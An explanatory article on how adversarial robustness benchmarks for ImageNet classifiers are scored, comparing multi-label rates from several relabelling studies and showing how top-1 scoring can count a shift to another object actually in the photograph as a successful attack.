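# Top-1, top-k and multi-object scoring in robustness benchmarks for high-resolution images

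## How is a classifier's robustness scored, and what does the score assume?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one category, such as "golden retriever" or "tennis ball", from a fixed list. A robustness benchmark measures how reliably the classifier still picks the right category after someone alters the picture slightly, usually too little for a person to notice. Ordinary neural networks do very badly on these benchmarks. A network that classifies three in four photographs correctly can get all of them wrong after imperceptible changes.

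The standard robustness score depends only on whether the classifier's first choice still matches the label that the benchmark's makers gave the picture. But many photographs show several objects, each with its own category. If a picture shows a dog beside a tennis ball and a small change moves the classifier's first choice from the dog to the ball, the standard score counts a successful attack, although both answers describe the picture. Judging how much this matters, and what drawbacks other scoring rules would have, requires the definitions behind the standard score.

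### From an image to an answer

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three colour values stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Software usually rescales these values to run from 0 to 1. Here $x$ denotes the full list of values. A classifier with $C$ classes computes $C$ numbers from $x$, one per class, called logits. A higher logit $f(x)_c$ indicates stronger support for class $c$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one and keeps their order, so logits and probabilities rank the classes identically.

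The top-1 answer is the class with the highest logit:

$$F(x) = \arg\max_{c}\, f(x)_c$$

The top-k answer is the set of k classes with the highest logits. If a network assigns logits of 9.1 to "golden retriever", 8.7 to "tennis ball", 7.9 to "Labrador retriever" and lower logits to every other class, its top-1 answer is "golden retriever" and its top-3 answer is all three named classes.

Each image in the benchmark has one class $y$, its original label. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which $F(x) = y$. Top-k accuracy is the share for which $y$ is in the top-k set. If the example's original label is "tennis ball", the network is wrong at top-1 and right at top-2. Neither measure accounts for how close the class scores were.

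### Attacks and budgets

An adversarial example is an altered image $x' = x + \delta$ that the classifier gets wrong, where the alteration $\delta$ is small. The alteration counts as small if its size is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The two most common measures of size are L-infinity, the largest change to any single colour value, and L2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

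The usual L-infinity budget for photographs is 4/255. An attacker may move every colour value at once, each up or down by at most four of the 255 steps, or about 1.6% of the range. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values. An L2 budget instead limits the combined size of all the changes. With an L2 budget of 0.5 on a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the attacker can change one colour value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by a little over two steps each.

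Attacks also differ in their goals. *MIMIR* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for training robust networks, distinguishes untargeted from targeted attacks. An untargeted attack aims only to lower accuracy, so it succeeds on an image if the classifier outputs any class other than $y$, which could be any of 999 wrong classes when there are 1,000 in total. A targeted attack has to produce one chosen wrong class.

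Most attacks use the network's gradients to find their changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most widely used, starts from the image or a random point near it and computes how the loss would respond to a change in each colour value. The loss is normally the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to $y$. PGD shifts every value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. Adversarial training, the main defence, runs attacks like this during training and teaches the network to give the attacked images their original labels.

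### Robust accuracy, with and without a label

Robust accuracy is the share of images on which no permitted change can dislodge the original label. For $n$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$:

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : F(x') = y_i \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x_i\| \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

The word "every" makes this a worst-case measure. One bad point among all the permitted alterations is enough to lose the image.

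Local robustness differs from robust accuracy, though writers sometimes conflate them. A classifier is locally robust at $x$ if $F(x') = F(x)$ for every $x'$ within the budget, whatever the correct label is. A program that always answers "tennis ball" is locally robust everywhere, but with 1,000 equally common classes its robust accuracy is 0.1%. Since the unaltered image is itself within the budget, an image counts towards robust accuracy exactly when the classifier labels it correctly and is locally robust there. Robust accuracy can therefore never exceed ordinary accuracy. Measuring local robustness instead doesn't solve the problem with the picture of the dog and the ball, because a switch from one answer to the other still violates local robustness.

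No one can test every permitted alteration of a photograph. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's main leaderboard, that computing robustness exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. In practice, researchers run attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. The measured score is therefore an upper bound on the true one.

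The software guide that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues publish under the same title, *RobustBench*, includes a small example of how one network's score depends on the attacks used. The network, which was adversarially trained, correctly classifies 46 of 50 images, or 92%. Under a basic PGD attack, its accuracy falls to 58%. A stronger variant makes it misclassify 19 of the 46, leaving 27 correct, or 54%. A second variant with a different loss then causes one more error, which lowers the score to 52%.

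A reported robust accuracy can be much higher than the accuracy that remains under stronger attacks. One defence's designers reported 52.4%, but the standard suite of attacks reduced this to 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues reduced it to 7.40% by rerunning one attack from the suite with 30 random starts instead of one. Smaller gaps remain among today's best models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, reports 75.28% for one leading small-image network under the standard suite. The software guide lists the same network at 73.10%, presumably because its maintainers look for the lowest figure that any attack has produced.

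A certificate is a proof, exact or with a stated probability, that no change within the budget can alter the prediction. Certificates also exist for top-k answers. The share of images that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy, since an image without a proof may still be safe. Croce and colleagues leave certificates out of their measurements because, they argue, these bounds often fall far below the true robust accuracy, especially for networks not trained for certification. A leaderboard score of 60% therefore means that 60% of images were still classified correctly under the attacks tried so far, and that the true robust accuracy is 60% or less.

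### The test sets, and what "high-resolution" means

Most of this research uses two image datasets. CIFAR-10 has ten broad classes, such as "deer", and its images are 32 by 32 pixels, each with one main object. ImageNet-1k has 1,000 classes, many of them narrow, such as individual dog breeds. Its 50,000 validation images usually serve as the test set. These photographs vary in size, so a typical program shrinks each one until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then crops a 224 by 224 square from the center. The attacker works on that square, so objects near the edge of the original photograph may be missing from the attacked image.

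In this literature, a "high-resolution" image is about 224 pixels a side, far below what a phone camera produces. The term is relative to datasets such as CIFAR-10, which *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) calls "tiny and low-resolution". *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) likewise contrasts ImageNet with "low resolution datasets like CIFAR-10". A 224-pixel-square image holds 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image and has room for a second object that a person can recognise.

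### The RobustBench protocol for ImageNet

Attacking all 50,000 validation images would take too long, so Croce and colleagues drew 5,000 at random and used the same ones for every model. The perturbation budget is 4/255 in the L-infinity norm. Models may differ in resizing, cropping and input resolution. Croce and colleagues treat these differences as design choices, but concede that they make the attacker's search space not fully comparable between models.

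The attack is AutoAttack, a suite of four methods that run one after another, each only on the images that are still classified correctly. The first two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes. One raises the cross-entropy, and the other works on a rescaled margin between logits. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that reaches a given wrong class. The fourth, Square Attack, searches by trial and error without gradients. Although FAB targets particular classes, the scoring is untargeted. An image counts as misclassified as soon as the top-1 answer differs from $y$, whatever the new answer is. RobustBench labelled its early leaderboards as untargeted.

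Croce and colleagues exclude from the benchmark networks whose gradients are zero, networks that answer at random, and networks that run an optimisation for each prediction, because such designs tend to make the attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. They also attach a warning to any result where Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Square Attack does not use gradients, so a further drop of that size probably means the gradient attacks did not work properly.

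As of May 2026, the top ImageNet entry in the table of models that Croce and colleagues keep in the software guide was the MIMIR version of Swin-L, a large transformer network. The network is first trained to reconstruct clean images from attacked versions with most of their patches missing, and then goes through adversarial training. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, with each of the 5,000 images worth 0.02 percentage points.

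| Model | Right before attack | Right under attack | Lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIR Swin-L (first) | 78.62% (3,931) | 59.68% (2,984) | 947 images |
| Earlier robust Swin-L (second) | 78.92% (3,946) | 59.56% (2,978) | 968 images |
| Robust ResNet-50 of 2019 | 62.56% (3,128) | 29.22% (1,461) | 1,667 images |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52% (3,826) | 0.00% (0) | 3,826 images |

The gap between the bottom row and the others shows the field's progress. The top two rows differ by six images, which is too few to mean much. Croce and colleagues found that changing only the software version could shift a model's ordinary accuracy by up to 0.16 points on these 5,000 images, more than the leader's margin of 0.12. The choice of images has a larger effect. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% for the second-placed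 Swin-L, measured on a random sample of 1,000 validation images.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports a higher figure than the table's top row. Its giant network, trained with the web-scale DataComp-1B collection, beats the previous L-infinity record on ImageNet under AutoAttack by 11.4%. The table does not include this network, though the website's full leaderboard has a few models that the table lacks.

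Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. The 30 robust ImageNet models that Bunzel took from RobustBench average 73.12% top-1 accuracy before the attack, which is 8.52 points below the same architectures with ordinary training. Under the attack, their average falls to 46.69%.

High robust accuracy is also weaker evidence of human-like vision than it may seem. Reznik and colleagues took four robust ImageNet classifiers, including a Swin-L and a ConvNeXt-L from RobustBench, and generated 1,008 images on which pairs of them confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two disputed categories. Each model predicted people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images built to set it against another model, which is about chance. The majority view of the other participants predicted those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The images were artificial and designed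 to make the models disagree, so the result does not carry over directly to photographs. But robust accuracy covers only the immediate surroundings of each test image and does not measure where the borders between classes run elsewhere.

### One image, one right answer

The definition of a successful attack assumes that $y$ is still the true label after the image is altered. Croce and colleagues say that the permitted changes are typically chosen to ensure this. The assumption is easy to accept when each colour value can change by only four steps, since a change that small does not turn a picture of a retriever into a picture of something else. The definition also counts every class other than $y$ as an error, which is fair only if $y$ is the single right answer.

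CIFAR-10 mostly meets that condition, but ImageNet photographs often do not. When a photograph shows both a golden retriever and a tennis ball, the rule counts a change from "golden retriever" to "tennis ball" the same as a change to "teapot". The attack doesn't distinguish between them either, because raising the cross-entropy means lowering the probability of $y$, whichever other class gains it. In the example with logits of 9.1 and 8.7, closing the gap of 0.4 is enough to change the prediction. Under attack, the leading model misclassifies 947 images that it had classified correctly, and its score doesn't show how many of those were assigned to another class that is in the photograph.

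## How many benchmark images contain more than one labelled object?

An attack can move a classifier from one correct answer to another only if the image has at least two correct answers. To count such images in the ImageNet validation set, annotators have to give each image x a label set L(x), which contains every benchmark class they accept as correct. An image is multi-label if L(x) has two or more classes. Several teams have compiled label sets since 2020, and their headline shares of multi-label images range from 11.0% to 33.3%, although all of them labelled images from the same collection.

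### Where the single label comes from

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's makers assigned the labels. They took their classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. For each class, they queried several search engines with its name and synonyms, plus terms from the parent class, so the queries for "whippet" included "whippet dog". The query fixed the label before anyone had looked at the photograph. Crowd workers then saw a description of one class above a grid of candidate photographs, and ticked those that contained an object of that class. Their instructions were to ignore clutter. They never chose between classes or knew what the other classes were.

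This procedure confirms that the labelled object is somewhere in the picture, but not that it is the main object or the only one. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph originally labelled "picket fence" in which the fence is behind people whose clothes match the classes "gown", "suit" and "bow tie". When Tsipras and colleagues asked new annotators to pick the main object, the majority picked something other than the original label in 650 of 2,156 multi-object images (30%). Often the label named a distinctive object, such as a pickelhaube (a spiked helmet), while the annotators chose the military uniform worn with it.

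An image can have two valid labels without containing two objects. The class list contains near-duplicates such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". An African elephant with visible tusks also belongs to the class "tusker", and a cardigan may also count as "wool". Other photographs are ambiguous, such as one of a stretch of water that could be a lake or the sea. If an attack changes the prediction from one such label to the other, it counts as an error just as a change from dog to ball does, so these cases also matter for robustness. Each relabelling team had to decide whether to count them.

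### ReImageNet

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) presents ReImageNet, the most thorough relabelling so far, which covers all 50,000 validation images. The team trained seven annotators and sorted the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related ones, so that nobody had to remember the whole list. Before labelling a group, the annotator studied its photographs and wrote a working definition of each class, because the official names are often misleading. The class "ear", for example, is officially a spike of grain, but nearly all of its photographs show corn.

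For each image, the software showed annotators up to five boxes proposed by an object detector and the 20 classes that a second model ranked highest, with example photographs. Annotators could accept, edit or ignore these suggestions. They drew a box around each object and gave it a class, or several classes if more than one applied. They drew a single box around a group of five or more objects of the same class.

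The annotators first tried to label every visible object. They ended up zooming in on things a few dozen pixels wide that they could recognise only from context, and the labels came to depend on how hard each person looked. Volkov and colleagues therefore switched to labelling objects that stand out when a person first sees the picture, roughly those noticed within five seconds. A photograph can still have many labels under this rule. One originally labelled "computer mouse" now has eight, including "desk", "T-shirt" and "window shade".

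The results divide the validation set as follows. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| Label set in ReImageNet | Contains the original label | Does not contain it | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class | 28,685 (57.4%) | 2,763 (5.5%) | 31,448 (62.9%) |
| Two or more classes | 15,279 (30.6%) | 1,387 (2.8%) | 16,666 (33.3%) |
| No class | – | 1,886 (3.8%) | 1,886 (3.8%) |
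| Total | 43,964 (87.9%) | 6,036 (12.1%) | 50,000 |

Volkov and colleagues report that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, which matches the sum of the middle column: 2,763 images with one correct label that differs from the original, 1,387 with several correct labels that all differ from the original, and 1,886 that show nothing from the 1,000 classes. Wrong labels and missing labels are mostly separate problems, since the original label is correct but incomplete on 15,279 of the 16,666 multi-label images. The problem of the dog and the ball can arise on any of those 15,279 images.

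About half of the multi-label images (8,463) have exactly two labels, and 970 have six or more. In 912 of the multi-label images, one object has several labels and no second box has a label of its own. That leaves 15,754 images, or 31.5% of the validation set, with at least two separately boxed classes.

The 33.3% figure may be a high estimate. Volkov and colleagues attribute it to their originally exhaustive labelling, so some tiny objects labelled under the first rule may still be in the data. A second pass over the images is under way, but they expect only minor refinements. The labels also cover whole photographs, including objects that the usual central crop removes.

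The suggestions on screen could have pushed the labels in either direction. In an earlier study by the same group, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), annotators rechecked difficult images for which the language model GPT-4o had given answers that differed from their labels. In about half the cases, they adopted the model's answer or added it to their own. This shows that careful, trained people miss things, but it isn't an error rate for the dataset because the images were chosen for these differences.

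### Four earlier counts

Volkov and colleagues list four earlier multi-label rates (11.0%, 14.9%, 18.3% and 21.6%) next to their own. The studies that produced these rates counted different things, so the figures are not successive estimates of one quantity.

The 11.0% figure from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applies only to ImageNet validation images flagged as possibly mislabelled. An algorithm flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 images, and five crowd workers per image judged whether it showed the original class, the algorithm's suggestion, both or neither. A majority saw both in 597 images, which is 11.0% of the flagged images but only 1.2% of the validation set. Nobody checked the other 44,560 images. The paper also includes the 597 in the 2,916 "errors" (5.8%) it reports for ImageNet, even though most of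 the workers saw the original label's object in them.

The 14.9% comes from ReaL ("reassessed labels"), which Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues introduced in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). They used six models to propose candidate labels, about seven per image. For 25,111 images, all the models agreed with the original label, so the team kept it without human review. For the other 24,889, five raters judged each candidate and were told to answer yes only if they were 95% sure. A statistical model then weighted the raters' answers by each rater's estimated reliability. The final set has 57,553 labels on 46,837 images, and the other 3,163 images have no label.

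ReaL has 7,443 multi-label images, or 14.9% of its 50,000 images. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) reports about 16% from the same labels because it excludes images with no label. Beyer and colleagues give approximately 29%, as a share of the images they re-annotated.

Shankar and colleagues used a wider pool of suggested labels, taken from the top predictions of 72 models on 20,000 validation images and 20,683 images from a newer test set. Three of the researchers reviewed all 182,597 distinct predictions over three months. They found more than one correct label on 18.2% of the validation images (Volkov and colleagues round the same data to 18.3%). A label could count as correct only if at least one of the 72 models had ranked it first.

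Tsipras and colleagues found more than one labelled object in 21.6% of images, using a sample of ten images per class. They collected about 14 candidate labels per image by combining the original label with the top-5 predictions of ten models. One group of annotators narrowed these to a handful, and a second group chose one label for each distinct object. Synonyms for the same object are therefore not counted separately, but a car and its wheel count as two objects.

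| Relabelling | Images covered | Labels that annotators could accept | Multi-label images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440, all flagged as suspect | The original and one suggestion | 597 (11.0%) |
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000, with 24,889 sent to raters | About seven per image, from six models | 7,443 (14.9%) |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | Any first choice of 72 models | 3,657 (18.3%) |
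| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000, ten per class | Usually fewer than five per image | 2,156 (21.6%) |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | Any class, with 20 suggestions on screen | 16,666 (33.3%) |

### Why no single rate is the true one

Part of the spread comes from the candidate labels. People can't accept a label they aren't offered, and they overlook objects they aren't prompted to look for. After Shankar and colleagues' first review, five of them trained for the full 1,000-class task and labelled 2,000 of the images themselves. In a second review, they checked their own answers as well as the models', now knowing the classes much better, and added labels to 531 of the 2,000 images. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues cite a multi-label rate of 30.0% from the same study, on a sample of 1,000 validation images. If those images are from the second review, which seems likely, the team's estimate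 rose from 18.2% to 30.0% mainly because its members looked again with more knowledge and more candidates.

The share of multi-label images also depends on which classes are counted. Before ReImageNet, Kisel and colleagues had relabelled 625 of the 1,000 classes, leaving out most of the wild animals that only an expert can tell apart. Of the images in those classes, 37.9% were multi-label (11,834 of 31,250). If those labels have changed little since, the rate in the other 375 classes must be about 26%, because the overall rate is 33.3%. A photograph of a desk has more extra labels than a photograph of a bird on a branch. In ReaL, more than three quarters of the images that contain a desktop computer also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk.

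The remaining differences between the figures are a matter of convention. Annotators need a rule to decide whether a sock on a distant passer-by belongs in the label set, or whether "wool" counts when the picture shows a cardigan, because the photograph doesn't determine either. Each rule gives a different rate, and more careful annotation under one rule won't make the rates converge. Some figures still suit a given purpose better than others. ReaL's 14.9% is probably too low for judging attacks, since half of its images kept a single label without review, and a photograph of a dog and a ball would be among them if every model had answered "dog". ReImageNet's 33.3% may include objects too small for a classifier ever to name.

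These two rates would mean about 740 and 1,670 multi-label images among the 5,000 randomly drawn images in RobustBench. Even the lower figure is far larger than the six images that separate the top two models. The number of multi-label images that change the score may be smaller, because the attack must also end on one of the other valid labels.

### Test sets built from ImageNet

Researchers also measure robustness without an attacker, on test sets derived from ImageNet. ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as noise and blur to the validation photographs, and ImageNet-P contains sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame. Both keep the original labels, so every missing or wrong label carries over. Heavy blur may, however, hide a small second object.

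A second group of test sets pairs new images with ImageNet's classes. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection procedure. ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because a classifier mislabelled them, ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches. ObjectNet shows everyday objects in varied surroundings, and CounterAnimal shows animals against backgrounds that tend to mislead a classifier.

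ImageNetV2 is the most closely studied of these. In *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, Anzaku, Hong and colleagues (2024) relabelled its 10,000 images using 20 candidate labels per image from one strong model. Fourteen annotators worked in pairs, and five others with more experience reviewed the 6,425 images where a pair disagreed or rejected the original label. The team found two or more labels on 47.88% of the images and none on 1.29%.

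Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues contrast this 48% with ReaL's 16% for the original validation set, and argue that the difference explains much of the 11 to 14 point drop in accuracy that models show on ImageNetV2. But the two rates come from different procedures. People reviewed every ImageNetV2 image with 20 candidate labels available, whereas half of the ReaL images were never shown to a rater. Shankar and colleagues used the same procedure for both test sets and found rates of 30.0% for the original set and 34.4% for ImageNetV2 in their samples of 1,000 images. ImageNetV2 probably has more multi-label images, but a gap of four points is more believable than one of 32.

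For the other test sets in this group, Volkov and colleagues estimate label errors indirectly. They ran two very different models, GPT-5.4, a language model that accepts pictures, and SigLIP2-g, which matches pictures to short texts, and kept only the images on which both gave the same answer. On the original validation set, the shared answer was wrong according to ReImageNet's labels 4.74% of the time. On ImageNetV2, it differed from the benchmark's label 11.15% of the time. They attribute the excess of 6.41 points to bad labels in ImageNetV2, which amounts to 436 of the 6,801 images they kept. For test sets with fewer classes, they recalculated the 4.74% baseline on those classes alone.

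| Test set | Images | Both models agree | Shared answer contradicts the label | Baseline on ImageNet | Estimated label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 6,801 | 11.15% | 4.74% | 436 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 3,541 | 14.80% | 2.57% | 433 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 22,622 | 4.99% | 2.97% | 456 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 33,120 | 13.38% | 4.74% | 2,861 |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 11,916 | 8.96% | 5.30% | 436 |
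| CounterAnimal | 13,334 | 10,444 | 4.76% | 1.95% | 293 |

Volkov and colleagues call the last column a lower bound. This is partly justified, because the method ignores images on which the models disagree (more than half of ImageNet-A), and those can have wrong labels too. But the bound also depends on the two models sharing mistakes no more often on the new images than on the old ones. Volkov and colleagues chose these models because their errors are supposed to be uncorrelated. If that were strictly true, the models would almost never predict the same wrong class out of 1,000, and the baseline would be close to zero instead of 4.74%. Some of that 4.74% may be errors left in ReImageNet, but the rest must be mistakes the models share.

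Shared mistakes are likely to be more frequent on unusual images. Among the 2,000 images that Shankar and colleagues labelled by hand, all 72 of their models failed on the same 27. For 25 of those, at least one of the five people tested was right. The 72 models were older and more alike than GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, and they didn't necessarily agree on the wrong answer. ImageNet-A consists entirely of pictures selected because models failed on them, so its estimate of 433 may include many correct labels that both GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g got wrong in the same way. This selection can also bring in bad labels, because a correct answer counts as a failure when the label is wrong. The method can't separate these two effects, so people would have to check the pictures themselves.

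The method also applies a looser standard to the original validation set, where the models' shared answer can match any label in ReImageNet's set, than to the derived test sets, where it must match the benchmark's own label. Suppose an ImageNetV2 photograph shows a dog and a tennis ball but is labelled only "tennis ball". If both models answer "dog", the method records a label error even though the ball is there. If both answer "tennis ball", it records no error, and the missing "dog" label goes undetected. The estimates therefore mix wrong labels with incomplete ones and miss most of the incomplete ones. For ImageNetV2, the method yields 436 errors, while the annotators found 4,788 photographs with more than one valid label.

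## When does top-1 scoring count a correct answer as a successful attack?

Volkov and colleagues added seven labels to the photograph originally labelled "computer mouse": "computer keyboard", "space bar", "desk", "cellular telephone", "sweatshirt", "T-shirt" and "window shade". Suppose a classifier gives the mouse a logit of 8.0, the keyboard 7.7, the desk 6.0, the phone 5.5, the sweatshirt 5.0, the T-shirt 4.5 and a toaster, which isn't in the photograph, 1.0. These logits are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

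The top-1 answer is "computer mouse", so the benchmark counts the image as correct. If a small change then lifts the keyboard above the mouse, the benchmark records a successful attack, although the photograph does show a keyboard. In general, this happens when an altered image $x'$ meets the following conditions:

$$F(x) = y, \qquad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad F(x') \in L(x) \ \text{ and } \ F(x') \ne y$$

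The original label $y$ can also be wrong. One photograph is labeled "pier", but Volkov and colleagues found only a suspension bridge and a cliff in it. Top-1 scoring counts "pier" as correct, so an attack that changes the classifier's answer from "pier" to "suspension bridge" counts as a success, even though the new answer is right. ReImageNet contains 4,150 images whose original label is wrong and for which at least one other class is right.

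The conditions apply only if the original photograph's label set still fits the altered photograph, which it doesn't if the attacker adds an object.

### How far a small change can move two scores

Whether the keyboard can overtake the mouse depends on the gap between their logits and on how far the budget lets an attacker move it. The calculation is exact for a linear classifier, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of the colour values, $f(x)_c = w_c \cdot x + b_c$. The gap between classes $a$ and $b$ is then

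$$g(x) = f(x)_a - f(x)_b = (w_a - w_b) \cdot x + (b_a - b_b)$$

Adding a change $\delta$ to the image shifts the gap by $(w_a - w_b) \cdot \delta$. Under an L-infinity budget, no single colour value can move by more than ε, so each colour value $i$ contributes at most $\varepsilon\,|w_{a,i} - w_{b,i}|$ to the shift. Adding up these contributions gives the bound:

$$|g(x + \delta) - g(x)| \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_i |w_{a,i} - w_{b,i}| \;=\; \varepsilon\, \|w_a - w_b\|_1$$

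The sum is the L1 distance between the two lists of weights. To reach the bound, an attacker moves every colour value by the full ε, lowering it where the mouse has the larger weight and raising it where the keyboard does. Values already close to 0 or 1 can't always move that far, so the real shift may be a little smaller.

Suppose the L1 distance between the weights is 40 for every pair of classes. The average difference per weight is then less than 0.0003, because a standard ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values. But a budget of 4/255 can move the gap between two classes by 40 × 4/255, or about 0.63. The mouse leads the keyboard by only 0.3, so the attacker can reverse their order with a budget of about 2/255. To overtake the mouse, the desk would need about 13/255, the phone 16/255, the sweatshirt 19/255, the T-shirt 22/255 and the toaster 45/255. These are minimum budgets for becoming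 the top-1 answer, because a class must overtake every other class, not just the mouse.

At the usual budget, an attacker can make this classifier switch its answer only to "computer keyboard". Top-1 scoring counts the attack as successful, even though no permitted change can make the classifier name something that isn't in the photograph.

Attackers often treat deep networks as linear over short distances, although they aren't. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, derive the basic attack step by replacing the loss near the image with a linear function. The bound also holds for deep networks if the L1 distance is replaced with the largest L1 norm of the gap's gradient anywhere within the budget. In a network without adversarial training, this norm can be large enough for an attack to reach distant classes. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports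 attacks on 18 ImageNet models in which the target was the class with the lowest predicted probability. Two attack methods still succeeded close to 100% of the time.

### Why attacks favour the runners-up

Standard attacks push hardest towards classes that already score well. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. With $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ for its probability, it is

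$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = -(1 - p_y)\, \nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

The attack weights each rival class's logit in proportion to that class's current probability. If the seven classes in the desk example were the only ones, the keyboard would have a probability of 0.36 and the toaster 0.0004, so the first step of the attack would give the keyboard's logit about 800 times as much weight as the toaster's.

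Other parts of AutoAttack choose the runners-up explicitly. The attack that works on the margin between logits targets, in turn, the nine incorrect classes that score highest on the unaltered image. Croce and Hein tested it at 4/255 on 1,000 ImageNet images, using a robust model that classified 63.4% of them correctly before the attack. Targeting the nine runners-up reduced the model's accuracy to 27.7%, while a version without targets reduced it to 32.0%. The full suite of four attacks reduced it to 27.6%, so the other three broke only one image that the runner-up attack had missed. FAB, another attack in the suite, has a version for datasets with many classes that aims first at the second most likely class, according to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019).

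The scoring is still untargeted, so the 27.7% doesn't show how many images ended up labelled as one of the nine runners-up. But in a photograph of a desk, those nine may well include the keyboard, the phone and the desk itself, and the attack tries them first.

### Three attacked outputs

The table gives three outputs that an attack on the desk photograph might produce, with the same invented logits as a starting point.

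| Class | In the photograph | Before attack | Output A | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer mouse (original label) | Yes | **8.0** | 7.8 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| Computer keyboard | Yes | 7.7 | **8.0** | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Desk | Yes | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | **7.0** |
| Cellular telephone | Yes | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Sweatshirt | Yes | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| T-shirt | Yes | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
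| Toaster | No | 1.0 | 1.0 | **9.0** | 1.0 |
| Top-1 score | | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

In output A, two nearly tied classes have swapped ranks. The gap between them changed by 0.5, which is within the 0.63 that the linear classifier allows. In output B, the highest-scoring class is an object that isn't in the photograph, but the mouse and the keyboard still rank next. In output C, the network barely recognizes the mouse, but its five highest-scoring classes are all in the photograph.

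Only a less stable network could give B or C. For B, the gap between the mouse and toaster scores must change by 8.5. At 4/255, that requires an L1 distance of at least 542 between the two classes' weights, instead of 40. For C, the gap between the mouse and desk scores must change by 6.0, which requires a distance of at least 383.

Top-1 scoring treats all three outputs alike. Many attacks try to maximise the margin between the highest rival logit and the logit of the original label, which is 0.2 for A, 1.5 for B and 4.0 for C. By this margin, the output that names the desk (C) is the most successful attack and the one that names a toaster (B) is second, so the ranking doesn't match how false the outputs are.

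### Where attacks on real photographs end

Stock and Cisse came closest to measuring how often top-1 scoring counts a correct answer as a successful attack. They attacked a ResNet-101 that had no adversarial training, using the validation images of 20 ImageNet classes and up to ten steps of 0.001 each. Its accuracy fell from 77.31% to 7.96%. They then showed five crowd workers each altered image with the network's new answer and asked whether that class was relevant to the image. At least four of the five said yes for 22.01% of the new answers.

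Some of these answers are second names for the same object. In one example, the original label is "jeep", the attacked network answers "ambulance", and the vehicle has a red cross on it. "Relevant" is also a lenient standard, which a worker might apply to something that merely goes with the scene. Even so, the workers rejected most of the new answers. By contrast, they accepted about 58% of the network's ordinary mistakes on unaltered images from all 1,000 classes, which cut the error rate from 22.69% to 9.47%. The attack on this network mostly produced real errors, with perhaps one defensible answer in five.

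The share could well be higher for robust networks. If adversarial training reduces how far an attack can move the logits, the attack will mostly reach classes whose logits were already close to the top one, and in a crowded photograph some of those classes will be other objects in the picture. The 22% comes from an ordinary network on 20 classes, so it is weak evidence about a robust network on all 1,000. If it did apply to RobustBench's leading ImageNet model, it would cover about 208 of the 947 images that the model gets wrong because of the attack, or 4.2 percentage points.

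Four years later, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) published a much larger study, *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, which examined the classes that networks assign to attacked images. They used the 19,025 validation images that seven networks, from AlexNet to two vision transformers, all classified correctly. They altered these images with two attack methods, each time using one network to compute the change and the others to test it. An altered image that fools a network it wasn't built against is called a transferred adversarial example. The team collected 289,244 of them, about 15 per original image.

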